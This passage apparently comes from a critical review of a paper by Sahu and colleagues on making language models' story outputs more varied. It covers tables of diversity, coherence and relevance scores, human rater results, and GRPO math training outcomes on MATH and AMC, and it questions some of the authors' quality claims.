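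| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 → 0.55 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.42 → 0.48 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 → 0.50 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 → 0.48 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Variety rose for all five models, although only slightly for the last. The reward model scored the new stories higher for four of the five, but coherence and relevance fell for all of them. Sahu and colleagues' claim that their method doesn't sacrifice quality is too strong, since a story that is less relevant to its prompt is worse in at least one respect.

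Human raters preferred the new Llama model's stories for creativity in 70.3% of comparisons and for variety in 57.4%, though the variety result was not statistically significant. The raters agreed with each other about quality less often than chance would predict, so the team left those ratings out. The human results therefore support the claim about creativity but don't show whether the stories were better written.

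Finally, Sahu and colleagues tested whether the added variety helps a model learn mathematics. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on MATH problems and averaged the results over three runs.

| Starting model | MATH, before | MATH, after | AMC, before | AMC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.4% | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.8% |
| CreativeInstruct | 42.4% | 45.9% | 42.8% | 47.8% |

On MATH, both versions gained 3.5 points from GRPO, so the new model's five-point lead predates reinforcement learning. Only the AMC results suggest that the new model learned more from GRPO. It gained 5.0 points there, while the other version gained 0.6, possibly because varied attempts gave GRPO more to compare within each group.

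These accuracies are surprisingly low for Qwen3-8B. It solved 69.5% of the unconstrained problems in MathIF, many of which were harder, when it could use up to 16,384 tokens. Sahu and colleagues limited training rollouts to 2,048 tokens. If they used a similar limit in testing, the new model may have done better partly because it finished more of its answers within the limit.
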